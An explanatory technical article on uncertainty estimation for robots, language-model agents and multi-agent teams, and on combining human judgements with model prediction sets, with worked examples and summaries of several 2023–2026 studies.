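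Physical limits are easier to defend. If nobody on the pavement moves faster than 3 metres per second, a person predicted to stand still can be at most 6 metres from their predicted position after two seconds, whatever the robot does. Keeping that far from everyone would stop the robot on almost any street. For a robot that can stop within half a second, the limit falls to 1.5 metres, which may be practical on a wide pavement. A car at normal speed can't stop that quickly, so it can't use the smaller limit.

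People's reactions can also depend on how the robot behaved in the past, but Binny and Dixit, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, treat people's behaviour as a function of the current radius or plan. A commuter who learned last month that the robot always gives way may keep walking straight at it after the engineers reduce its margin. People's habits can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, which requires continual updates like those used for shifts in weather or traffic.

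For people, κ is better treated as a hypothesis to test at each update. Engineers can choose its value based on a trial, change the radius in small steps, and compare each new quantile with the radius in use. If the quantile exceeds the radius by more than chance would explain, people either reacted more strongly than κ allowed or changed for some other reason. The robot should then return to a wider margin, although people may not return to their earlier behaviour.

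## Estimating the reliability of language-model agents and teams

The agent that books the hospital's deliveries also works among people and programs that respond to it. Its actions are messages and calls to software tools, so engineers can't measure its errors in metres as they can for the robot. They have to estimate its uncertainty from the text it writes or from the probabilities its language model assigned to that text. Each message can be sensible and the parcel can still go to the wrong Dr Patel, so they also need an uncertainty estimate for the whole job.

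### Three ways to score a response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a whole response y to an input x is

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

where y_t is the t-th token. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. This score costs nothing extra, but it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. If the model writes "Ward 7" half the time and "It's on ward 7" the other half, the entropy is one bit even though the ward is never in doubt. Long responses also tend to score lower, because every token adds a negative term.

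Engineers can ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second model to group answers that imply each other, then computes the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean ward 7 and two mean ward 9, the entropy is 0.72 bits, regardless of how the answers are worded. Grouping actions is harder because, as Lin and colleagues point out, differently written database queries can return the same records, and a query can return different records after the database is updated.

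The third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Lin and colleagues report that these percentages tend to be high and rounded, depend on how the request is worded, and can become more overconfident over many steps. They also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written explanation may leave out a feature that influenced its answer. The model produces its stated confidence by a similar process, so the percentage may not reflect its internal state in a particular case.

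In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Park and colleagues (2026) compare the three methods and argue that their familiar weaknesses become serious obstacles for agents.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Theoretical basis | Main obstacle for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities, which most leading models do not consistently provide | None | Yes | Totals over long, free-form text are less informative |
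| Agreement among samples | Text only | High | Yes | Repeating a long run many times is too expensive |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Negligible | No | Confidence becomes inflated as the conversation grows and noisy tool results accumulate |

Engineers with more access to a model can show it its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it gives to the word "True". They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations and needs little enough compute to run at every step. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also predict wrong actions when an agent uses tools over a long run.

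Agents may also need more than one confidence score per step. Lin and colleagues cite Xuan and colleagues (2026), who found that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be miscalibrated in different directions. Lowering both by the same amount would then correct the one that is too high but worsen the other.

### What the agent does and what comes back

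All three methods normally score what the model writes, but the outcome of a booking also depends on what the user and the hospital's directory return. Oh and colleagues include both. In their formulation, turn i consists of an action A_i, an observation O_i (the reply from a user or tool) and an environment state E_i. The state holds the conversation log, which the agent can read, and the database, which it can see only through its tools. With entropy as the uncertainty measure U, the total for a run of T turns is

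U(run) = U₀ + Σ (a_i + o_i)

where the sum runs over the turns and U₀ is the entropy of the task specification and the user's first request together. The action term a_i is the entropy of A_i once the previous turn's state and observation are known. The observation term o_i is the entropy of O_i once the action and the current state are known. Methods for single questions usually keep only one action term. Methods for multi-step reasoning add up the action terms, average them or take the largest, and most of them ignore ambiguity in the request.

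Two runs can have the same total uncertainty but different risks of failure. Suppose the two Dr Patels are equally likely and neither the log nor the database shows which one the user means. An agent that picks one at random has one bit of action uncertainty and books the wrong doctor half the time. An agent that always asks has no action uncertainty, but the user's reply has one bit, after which the agent books the right doctor. Apart from the initial term, the total is one bit in both runs.

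Oh and colleagues therefore argue that an estimator has to model how questions reduce later uncertainty as well as how errors spread. They also list a related open problem, which is that high entropy at a step can mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work. For example, if either of two receptionists could confirm the ward, an agent that picks one at random has one bit of uncertainty but no added risk.

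The observation terms are hard to estimate because engineers rarely know the distribution of users' replies. One shortcut is to have the agent's own model estimate it. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model plays the user, so the true probabilities were available. The agent model's estimates differed markedly from them. The gap could be larger with real users, such as those in a hospital, because they write differently from language models.

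### Results on τ²-bench

Oh and colleagues also tested whether action uncertainty alone could predict which runs would fail. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Kimi-K2.5, and averaged each score over everything the agent wrote. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and domain | Tasks completed | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
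| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The best result, 0.685, means that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed one about two times in three. Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant rank correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5's telecom figures look similar but are based on very few failures, since the model failed only three or four tasks in every hundred. On retail tasks, its token-based scores did slightly worse than chance.

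Watching the scores during a run would not have helped much. In the telecom domain, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful runs, so an engineer could have seen an agent become more confident as it went wrong. Although newer models have since replaced both of these, and averaging is the simplest way to combine the scores, the results are a good reason not to assume that a method that works on single questions also works on whole tasks.

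### Why step confidences cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the confidence scores for each step, instead of averaging them, assumes that the steps are independent. If a booking takes twenty independent steps and the agent is right 95% of the time at each, it completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of bookings without an error. But an agent's steps are rarely independent, because each one uses the results of earlier ones.

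Lin and colleagues use a small example to show that multiplying calibrated confidences for the steps of a task need not give a calibrated confidence for the whole task. An agent must complete two steps, and a single flip of a fair coin determines whether each one succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each, and the product is 1/4. But the true chance of completing the task is 1/2 if both steps succeed on heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

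For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact result is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example, ρ is 1 or −1. For two steps that are each right 95% of the time, the joint probability can only lie between 90% and 95%, so multiplying does little harm. For twenty such steps it can lie anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the steps fail in the same runs, and 0% if a different step fails in each run.

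The correct product uses conditional probabilities. If Y_t is 1 when step t succeeds and 0 when it fails, the probability R that every step succeeds is

R = Π Pr(Y_t = 1 | all earlier steps succeeded)

An agent's chance of completing a run without an error is the product of each step's chance of being right given that every earlier step was right, however the steps depend on one another. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and each is right 95% of the time overall. If errors are independent, the agent completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its runs without an error. If each step after the first is instead right 99% of the time when everything before it was right, the agent completes 0.95 × 0.99¹⁹, or 78%. Each step can still be right 95% of the time overall here, because later steps fail more often in runs that have already gone wrong.

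Overconfidence has the opposite effect and raises the product. If this agent claims 99% at every step, each stated confidence is four points too high, but the product is 82%, close to the true 78%, because the two errors nearly cancel. If engineers corrected the step confidences to 95% and kept multiplying, the product would fall to 36%.

### How strongly steps depend on one another

Lin and colleagues derive how far the conditional probability at step k, written q_k, differs from the overall probability p_k:

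q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

Here R_{k−1} is the share of runs with no error before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between having no earlier error and succeeding at step k. If p_k is 95% and ρ_k is 0.1, the difference is 0.7 percentage points when 90% of runs are free of errors, but 4.4 points when only 20% are. A weak dependence can therefore matter a lot in long tasks, even if it hardly matters in short ones.

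They also measured the dependence between step errors. In chains of linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, the one where the reasoning steps shared a context. The confidence interval barely excluded zero and they did not correct for testing four conditions, so they treat this result as a hypothesis. The evidence was stronger in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which each action changes what the agent sees next. The correlation was positive for both models, and beyond the first few steps the product of step accuracies was always too low.

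The dominant error depends on the task. In the short question chains, overconfidence outweighed dependence, so the product of stated confidences was too high. In the longer ALFWorld runs, dependence had a substantial effect. Engineers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to measure both effects on their own runs. Lin and colleagues found few direct measurements by others.

Estimating the conditional probabilities directly takes a lot of data. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of twenty independent steps correctly, only about 377 of 1,000 recorded runs would reach the last step without an error, and fewer would if the agent were less reliable. Lin and colleagues suggest that when enough runs have labelled outcomes, it may be better to fit an estimate of overall success directly. They check the calibration of this estimate separately at fixed points along the run.

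### Errors that the agent can repair

All these products of probabilities also assume that one failed step ruins the run, but real agents can often repeat a failed call or change their plan. If the booking agent is right 95% of the time and repairs 80% of its errors before they matter, each step succeeds 99% of the time. A run of 20 independent steps then succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs.

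Engineers could make the product of the step labels equal the final outcome by definition if they labelled a step successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards, even if the step itself went wrong. But Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can observe such a label during the run, because it depends on whether any successful continuation exists. Engineers would have to estimate it, which is the same problem they started with.

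Another approach models repair explicitly. Lin and colleagues describe work by Tran-Truong and Le (2026), who treat an agent as moving between a few states until it reaches success or failure. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states and b the probabilities of moving from each of them straight to success. The probabilities of eventual success are then

r = (I − Q)⁻¹ b

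where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the booking agent has two unfinished states, "on track" and "in error". At each step on track, it finishes with probability 0.2, makes an error with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays on track. In error, it recovers with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise remains in error. The formula gives a 94% chance of success from the on-track state and 71% from the error state. If the agent could never recover, an agent on track would have only an 80% chance.

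The answer depends on choosing the right states. Opening the wrong patient file and emailing it to the wrong person are both errors, but only the first is easy to undo. The recovery rate also needs evidence, since Huang and colleagues (2024, cited in Lin and colleagues) found that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A directory provides such feedback when it rejects a nonexistent ward number, but not when it accepts a plausible wrong one.

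The right response to a run depends on how much an intervention would improve the result, so two runs with the same risk of failure can need different responses.

### What agreement between agents is worth

Suppose the hospital splits the work between a directory agent, which looks up wards, and a booking agent. The directory agent is 60% sure that Dr Patel is on ward 7, but it sends only "Dr Patel is on ward 7". The booking agent treats this as a fact, does its own part correctly 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence. If every booking needs the right ward, the probability that the booking is correct is actually 57% (0.60 × 0.95).

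Lin and colleagues describe DebUnc, a 2025 method by Yoffe and colleagues that attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message so that the receiver can give uncertain messages less weight. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate is reasonably accurate. Uncertainty can also be lost in shared memory, because one agent may save a guess without its confidence and another may later retrieve it as a fact.

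When several agents give the same answer, how likely it is to be right depends on how their errors are related. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-no question correctly 80% of the time, yes and no are equally likely, and the agents are equally accurate for both. If they err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time (0.512/0.520). Each independent vote multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4, so three matching votes give odds of 64 to 1. If the agents always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent's answer.

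Real teams probably fall in between. In the table below, the three agents share a single answer with probability s and otherwise answer independently. In this model, s is also the correlation between any two agents' errors.

| Shared fraction s | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are right | Majority answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
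| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

When agents share a tenth of their answers (s = 0.1), the error rate among unanimous answers rises from 1.5% to 4.8%, while majority accuracy falls by one percentage point. Engineers who check only the team's overall accuracy could miss this. Adding agents can make unanimous answers less reliable. With ten agents and the same s, a unanimous answer is right 90% of the time, because ten independent agents seldom all agree, so unanimity often means that they shared an answer.

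Engineers can use the second column to look for related errors. If they know that each agent is 80% accurate, independent errors would produce unanimity on 52% of questions. A much higher rate suggests that the agents' errors are related, perhaps because of shared training or because some questions may be harder for every agent. For example, if three agents all answer the same 60% of questions correctly and guess independently on the rest, each is 80% accurate, but their unanimous answers are right only 93% of the time.

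Lin and colleagues argue that agents with the same base model, training history or document search are likely to make the same errors, but they don't measure how often this happens. Communication can also produce a false consensus, in which the rest of the team adopts one agent's early, confident mistake. To detect this, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct who received which messages, test whether each agent would have voted differently without those messages, and give less weight to the votes that change. Agents with the same training could still make the same mistake without any messages, and this test would treat their votes as independent.

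### Comparing repeated runs with tensor decomposition

Votes also leave out most of what a team does. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, April 2026) presents MATU (Multi-Agent Tensor Uncertainty), a method that estimates uncertainty from the full record of several runs.

1. Run the same team on the same task ten times.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each message or tool result into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
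3. For each agent in each run, stack these lists into a table with one row per step.
4. Combine the tables into a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. This one is "ragged" because runs can have different numbers of steps.
5. Approximate the tensor with a small number of shared patterns, using a technique called PARAFAC2, and measure the reconstruction error, which is the part the patterns miss.
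6. Repeat the approximation with one pattern, two patterns and so on up to a limit, then add up the errors to get the uncertainty score.

A simpler case shows why this measures disagreement. Suppose each of ten runs produces a single list, which can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. If all ten arrows point the same way, one pattern reproduces them exactly and the error is zero. If five point east and five point north, one pattern can reproduce only five of them, leaving an error of √5, or about 2.2. Adding a second pattern removes that error. Runs that vary in more ways take more patterns to reproduce, so their total is higher.

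Chen and colleagues tested MATU on three frameworks for organising teams: Camel, where two agents take turns; AutoGen, where a central agent assigns tasks; and AnyMac, which chooses the next agent during the run. The tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge and questions that need several linked facts. They compared MATU with four baselines: the consistency of final answers, the consistency of whole conversations, the probability the model assigns to "True", and SAUP, which weights the uncertainty of each step by its importance.

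MATU had the highest AUROC in all 27 combinations of framework, task and model, with values from 0.55 to 0.75. Its biggest gains were on mathematics, where, for example, it scored 0.735 with Camel and the Llama 3.1 8B model, compared with 0.562 for the best baseline. Its AUROC averaged only 0.61 across the nine combinations that used GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models. At these values, many failed runs would still get uncertainty scores no higher than those of successful runs.

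MATU also responded to unsuitable instructions. When the researchers gave a team mathematics prompts for general-knowledge questions, MATU's normalised uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.92, while SAUP's rose from 0.29 to 0.46. In a mathematics case study, one pattern corresponded to a misreading of the question and was 2.29 times as strong in incorrect runs as in correct ones. Such a pattern could help an engineer find the cause of a failure, but the main score is a single number and can't show whether an agent, a tool or a message caused the variation.

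The computation required grows in proportion to the number of runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding model may miss subtle distinctions in specialised fields. The hospital would also need a safe copy of its booking system, because ten runs on the live one could send out ten robots. Since the score measures variation, it has the same weakness as an ensemble. It will be low even when the team sends the parcel to the wrong ward, if every run makes that same mistake in much the same way.

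### Adjusting confidence as agents exchange messages

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) estimates uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single run, which avoids the need for repeated runs. It suits teams in which every agent answers, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. UMAS keeps a running confidence for each agent and updates it after each revision.

1. Compute the log-probability of the agent's new response. Call this c.
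2. Compare each peer's running confidence from the previous round, c_j, with the agent's own, c_i, by computing (c_j − c_i)/c_i. Both values are negative, so the result is negative when the peer is more confident.
3. Convert each result to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Average these numbers over the peers and subtract the average from 1. The result is the trust weight w.
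4. Set the agent's new running confidence to (1 − w)c_i + wc.
5. At the end, average the running confidences of all agents over all rounds and reverse the sign. A higher score means more uncertainty.

Suppose the agent's running confidence is −20 and its new response has a log-probability of −12. If its only peer had a confidence of −10, the trust weight is 0.62 and the agent's running confidence rises to −15.0. If the peer had a confidence of −40, the weight is 0.27 and the agent's running confidence rises only to −17.8. So the same response gets less weight when the agent wrote it after reading a less confident peer.

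Li and colleagues' formula can't produce a weight near 1, the value they say indicates highly credible peers. Both confidences are negative, so the ratio in step 2 is always above −1 and the weight stays below 0.74 even if the peer is completely certain. The agent's earlier confidence therefore always gets at least a quarter of the weight.

The researchers tested UMAS on two team designs, Debate and DyLAN, using 200 questions from each of five sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and programming. They compared it with eight existing methods, four of which they also ran on condensed versions of the responses. These baselines scored only the team's final output. To separate the two parts of UMAS, they also tested a version that averages the log-probabilities of all responses without the trust weights. The table gives the average AUROC.

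| Method | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| Average over all responses | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| UMAS | 0.749 | 0.740 |

More than half of the gain came from including the whole conversation, which requires no theory of trust between agents. The trust weights added 4.6 points for Llama 4 Scout and 2.5 for GPT-4o mini, and helped most when the agents' confidences differed widely. On programming tasks with DyLAN and Llama 4 Scout, however, UMAS scored 0.570, slightly below the plain log-probability of the final output.

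The calculation took about 0.14 milliseconds after an 84-second run. In another experiment, Li and colleagues ran a team five times and kept the answer with the lowest uncertainty, which raised accuracy by 5.5 to 12.6 percentage points. Unlike the calculation alone, this method requires extra runs.

UMAS needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also assumes that agents cooperate and have similar roles. If one agent proposes a plan and another criticises it, high confidence in the criticism should lower confidence in the plan, but UMAS would count it as support. Li and colleagues acknowledge that UMAS can't detect a mistake that every agent makes with high confidence. MATU doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either.

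Scores such as UMAS are not probabilities. A UMAS score of 15 doesn't correspond to any fixed chance of failure, so engineers need labelled examples to decide when to act on it. Li and colleagues used 40 labelled questions to set each threshold for detecting wrong answers. A hospital would need far more to set a threshold for rare failures.

### Failures between agents

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how uncertainty can guide language models, reports that analyses of team failures identify misalignment between agents as a primary cause. These failures often come from faulty interactions, such as not asking for clarification when a message is ambiguous, rather than from one agent's mistake. Better estimates for each agent may therefore not be enough.

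Lin and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2026) on safety-critical deployments, where several investigations found that outdated data, unclear handovers to people and coordination delays had contributed more to failures than model error had. Several investigations are too few to establish a general rate, and Lin and colleagues say that the failures coordination adds have not been measured enough.

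Any such rate would also depend on how investigators assign blame. When the directory agent sends the wrong ward without mentioning its doubt, one investigator might blame the lookup and another the message. Engineers could test both explanations by replaying the run from that message in a safe copy of the system. In one replay, they would correct the ward, and in another they would leave it wrong but add "60% sure". If the booking agent checks the ward only in the second replay, passing on the doubt would have prevented the failure despite the wrong lookup.

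## Combining people's judgements with a model's

People also leave their doubts out of messages. Suppose the booking agent is 90% sure that Dr Patel is on ward 7 and checks with a receptionist, who says ward 9. No other ward is possible, and the receptionist is right 80% of the time, whichever ward is correct. If her errors are independent of the agent's, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds of 9 to 1 by 0.2/0.8, giving 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that ward 7 is correct. A system that treats her answer as certain would send the parcel to ward 9 and would usually be wrong.

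Knowing how sure she was would help the agent. Suppose she is right 98% of the time when she says "definitely" and 50% of the time when she says "I'm guessing". If she says "definitely ward 9", the chance of ward 7 falls from 90% to 16%, and the agent should follow her. The agent should ignore a guess, because it leaves the chance of ward 7 at 90%.

### Ways to record human uncertainty

The quickest method is to ask people to grade their confidence in each label, with options such as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Software then has to turn the grade into a number, although people mean different things by "probably". The grade also leaves out which alternatives the person has in mind. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, give the example of someone who is sure that a bird's beak isn't rounded but can't decide between dagger-shaped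 and pointed. That person's judgement might be best recorded as 70% dagger-shaped, 30% pointed and 0% rounded. Software that spreads the uncertainty across every shape would give "rounded" some probability too.

Asking for a probability for every option avoids this ambiguity, but it takes longer and many people give poorly calibrated numbers. Asking for a set of plausible options is a compromise, because the person doesn't have to give numbers and engineers can still measure how often the sets contain the correct option.

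Engineers can also ask several people and use the share of votes for each label. This measures how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is. Suppose ten people look at a blurred shape in front of the delivery robot, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that it is a dog. If each gives only the most likely label, all ten say "dog" and the vote share is 100%. If instead six are certain it is a dog and four are certain it is a bag, the vote share for "dog" is 60%. Averaging the probabilities people give for "dog" yields 60% in both cases.

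### The Cambridge study of 2023

Collins and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, studied what happens when a person who is unsure corrects a model. They used concept-based models, which first estimate features that people can understand, called concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The model then predicts a label, such as the bird's species, from those concepts. If a person corrects a concept, the model recalculates the label. Earlier work usually assumed that the person was certain and correct.

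The researchers first simulated doubt in two tasks, adding up handwritten digits and detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays. Even a little doubt made corrections much less useful to models trained only on labels that expressed no uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in them did harm.

They then used an existing set of bird pictures in which annotators had graded their own confidence. Changing the number assigned to "probably" sometimes greatly changed the accuracy of species predictions. Corrections based on labels pooled across annotators worked much better than those based on individual labels.

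Eighty-nine people recruited online each described two birds, dragging bars to give probabilities for the options under 28 concepts, for a total of 4,984 annotations. People tended to give too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and 0 and 100 were the most common answers. Most had a low calibration error, but partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. The reference answers were averages for each species, so someone who was rightly unsure about a hidden tail could still count as miscalibrated.

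Some corrections based on these annotations changed a wrong species to the right one, and others did the opposite. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about the study, also reports that people's feedback lowered the combined systems' overall performance. The models were small, older image classifiers, so the effects may differ in size in current systems. However, the ambiguity of "probably" comes from the annotation and would affect any model.

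### Prediction sets as advice

Models can also report their uncertainty to people, for instance as a conformal prediction set. A screen might show the robot's operator a 90% chance that the shape is a bag or a box.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is "underdefined". Suppose the operator's own probabilities are 50% for a dog, 30% for a bag and 20% for a box, and the software's set is {bag, box}. If this particular set has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the operator could divide the 90% between bag and box in the ratio 3 to 2. A bag is then most likely, at 54%, and a dog has a 10% chance. But the 90% is an average over all images. If sets for images this blurred contain the truth only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 40% for a dog and 36% for a bag. The operator should choose a bag in the first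 case and a dog in the second, but can't tell from the coverage guarantee which case applies.

One response is to require experts to pick from the model's prediction set. Straitouri and colleagues proposed this in 2023, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes. The requirement prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time unaided, the sets contain the truth 90% of the time, and the expert picks correctly from those sets 92% of the time. Overall accuracy rises to 83%, but if the sets' errors are unrelated to the expert's, then in 8% of all cases the expert makes a mistake they would have avoided alone. Straitouri and colleagues tested the original proposal only on simulated experts, though later work by the same group involved people.

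Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial in which people could ignore the advice. They recruited 450 members of the public and gave each person one of three tasks, with either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. Each combination of task and help had 50 participants. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set on calibration data and told participants the coverage. The table shows the effect of conformal sets on accuracy, measured as the difference in means divided by the standard deviation among participants.

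| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average conformal set size | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds (20 options) | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 options) | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classify a name in a sentence (20 options) | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained only one label, and in a follow-up experiment, slightly larger sets reduced accuracy on the emotion task from 59.1% to 56.9%.

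This is good evidence that sets of varying size help more than a fixed list of three. The trial did not include a group that saw the model's best answer with a probability, so it can't show that sets are better than that simpler display. Participants also saw the correct answer after each response, which could have taught them when to trust the advice, but a robot's operator often never finds out what the shape was. The participants were not experts, so an expert such as a radiologist might respond differently.

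### Why teams often do worse than their better member

The same trial shows that conformal sets can help people without leading to better decisions than the model makes alone. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model alone. The model alone also did better at classifying names. People with conformal sets beat both the model and unaided people only on the object task, where unaided people were already better than the model.

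A human-AI team shows complementarity when it does better than both the person and the model alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the errors of the person, the model and the team on the same data, and treats it as a yes-or-no property. Teams usually lack it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This does not contradict the trial, because most of the trial's gains were over unaided people.

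Whether a team can be more accurate than its best member depends on how the members' errors overlap and on how well someone can tell which member is right. Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases and a person in 80%, and the person makes the final choice after seeing the model's answer. The last column of the table shows how often the person must choose the right answer in cases where exactly one of them has it for the team to match the model's accuracy.

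| Errors | Both right | Only model right | Only person right | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy | Needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 97% | 59% |
| Mostly shared | 78% | 7% | 2% | 13% | 87% | 78% |

When a person and a model share errors, the best accuracy they can reach together is lower, and the person must side with the right answer more often just to match the model. A person who did so 65% of the time would improve on the model in the first row and do worse than it in the second. Someone who can't tell who is right may do best to accept the model's answer every time, which makes the two no more accurate than the model alone.

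Cresswell and colleagues found signs that people and the model shared some errors, since unaided people did worse on the cases for which the model produced larger sets. But other errors differed. The model's accuracy varied more across kinds of object than people's did, and people with the model's help sometimes did better than either alone, for example on candles and sandals. Where the model was especially weak, as with batteries and buckets, its advice tended to lower people's accuracy. Advice that improves accuracy on average can therefore still reduce it for some groups of cases.

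### Editing a person's set with two thresholds

Noorani and colleagues reverse the usual order. The person proposes a set of plausible answers, and software uses the model's probabilities to remove some labels and add others. Let H be the person's set, C the final set and Y the true label. The user chooses two limits:

P(Y not in C | Y in H) ≤ ε

P(Y not in C | Y not in H) ≤ δ

The first requirement limits "counterfactual harm", which here means removing a true answer that the person had included. The second requires the software to recover at least a share 1 − δ of the true answers the person missed. Noorani and colleagues also use the word "complementarity" for this second requirement, but it concerns what the set contains, not whether the team makes better decisions than either member would alone.

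Among all the rules that satisfy both limits, they look for the one with the smallest average set. Including a label always costs one unit of size. Its benefit is the probability p(y | x) that it is the truth, multiplied by a price that reflects how hard the relevant limit is to meet. One price, λ₁, applies to labels in the person's set and another, λ₂, to all other labels. A label is worth including when its price times its probability is at least 1. The best set is therefore

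C = { y in H with p(y | x) ≥ 1/λ₁ } together with { y not in H with p(y | x) ≥ 1/λ₂ }

The software therefore applies two thresholds to one list of probabilities. If H is always empty or always contains every label, only one threshold matters, and the rule reduces to a known result for ordinary conformal prediction.

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so Noorani and colleagues use the model's estimates and set the thresholds from data.

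1. Collect calibration cases that include the person's set, the model's probabilities and the true label.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.
3. Split the cases by whether the person's set contained the truth.
4. In the group where it did, take the conformal quantile of the scores at level 1 − ε. Call it b.
5. In the other group, take the conformal quantile at level 1 − δ. Call it a.
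6. In a new case, keep a label from the person's set if its score is at most b, and add any other label whose score is at most a.

Suppose an operator's sets contain the truth in 800 of 1,000 calibration cases, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3. Then b is the 761st smallest of 800 scores and a is the 141st smallest of 200. If b is 0.97 and a is 0.75, the software keeps each of the operator's labels that the model gives a probability of at least 3%, and adds any other label with at least 25%. If the operator proposes {dog, bag} and the model gives 55% to dog, 30% to child, 13% to box and 2% to bag, the final set is {dog, child}.

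As in ordinary split conformal prediction, both limits hold if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Overall coverage is then at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 90%. The guarantee for the second group is hard to use when the operator is very good, because there are few misses to learn from. To guarantee recovering 95% of missed answers, the software needs at least 19 recorded misses. With fewer, it has to add every label.

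The optimality result alone doesn't show that the person adds useful information. In the theorem, the person's set depends only on the inputs x. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, that set would add no information, and a single threshold would give the smallest sets for any overall coverage. The person's set can make the final set smaller only if the model's estimates are imperfect or the person knows something that isn't in the inputs.

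### Results with pooled and simulated experts

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-16H, a set of 1,200 images with 16 possible labels, which people had classified at four levels of visual noise. To build a "human" set for an image, the researchers pooled several people's labels and kept the one or two most frequent. The model was the image classifier VGG19. The table shows coverage and average set size. When the model worked alone, the researchers set its coverage to match that of the combined sets.

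| Noise and human set | Human set | Combined set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, top two | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Highest, top one | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Second lowest, top two | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Second lowest, top one | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |

At the highest noise, the combined sets beat the top-two human sets on both measures. Most of that improvement came from the model, which did nearly as well alone. Adding the human sets reduced the average set size by only 0.16 labels. With less noise, people were more accurate and contributed more. Using just their most frequent label reduced the average set size from 2.27 to 1.43 labels.

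At the highest noise level, the published results list δ as 0.70, but the reported coverage fits a required recovery rate of 70%, which would mean δ = 0.30 in the formulas above. Entering 0.70 as the permitted miss rate would give much lower coverage.

No expert took part live in any of the experiments, and two of the three used no human judgements at all.

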